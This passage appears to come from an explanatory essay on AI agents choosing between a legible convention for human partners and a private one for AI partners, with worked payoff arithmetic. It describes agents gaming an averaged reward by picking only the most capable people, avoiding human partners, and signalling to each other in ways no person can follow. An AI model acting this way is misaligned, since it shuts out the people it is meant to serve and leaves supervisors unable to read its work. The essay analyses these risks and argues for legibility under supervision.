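working with her, legibly: 8 + 8w

leaving her to work alone: 10 + w

The first is larger once w is above two sevenths, or about 0.29. For this to work, the reward has to count people the agent turned away. If it averaged only over the people the agent worked with, the agent could raise it by picking the most capable ones. The weight also must not drop when the stakes are high. In those cases, most of the models in Collins and colleagues' study gave less weight to the worker's enjoyment than people did.

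These payoffs are invented, and none of the experiments above compared the remedies with each other. Still, the example shows that assigning partners or raising the share of people among them makes the agent legible whichever partner it prefers, while complementary roles and a reward for the person's result change which partner it prefers.

An agent that can tell people from AI doesn't have to use one convention with every partner. It can use the private convention with other agents and the legible one with people, much as Shih and colleagues' agent keeps a separate small network for each partner. As the last column of the table shows, this always beats using only one convention, provided that the agent recognises its partners reliably. If it mistakes a person for an AI, it gets 2 instead of 8. When 40% of partners are people, it can mistake almost half of them for AI and still do better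 than an agent that always uses the legible convention. When 90% are people, it must mistake less than 4% of them to do better.

An agent that keeps both conventions still has a reason to avoid people, because it gets 10 with an AI partner and 8 with a person. Such agents also use signals no person can follow when they work together. That may be fine in a game, but if someone has to supervise their work, the agents need to use the legible convention with each other too.
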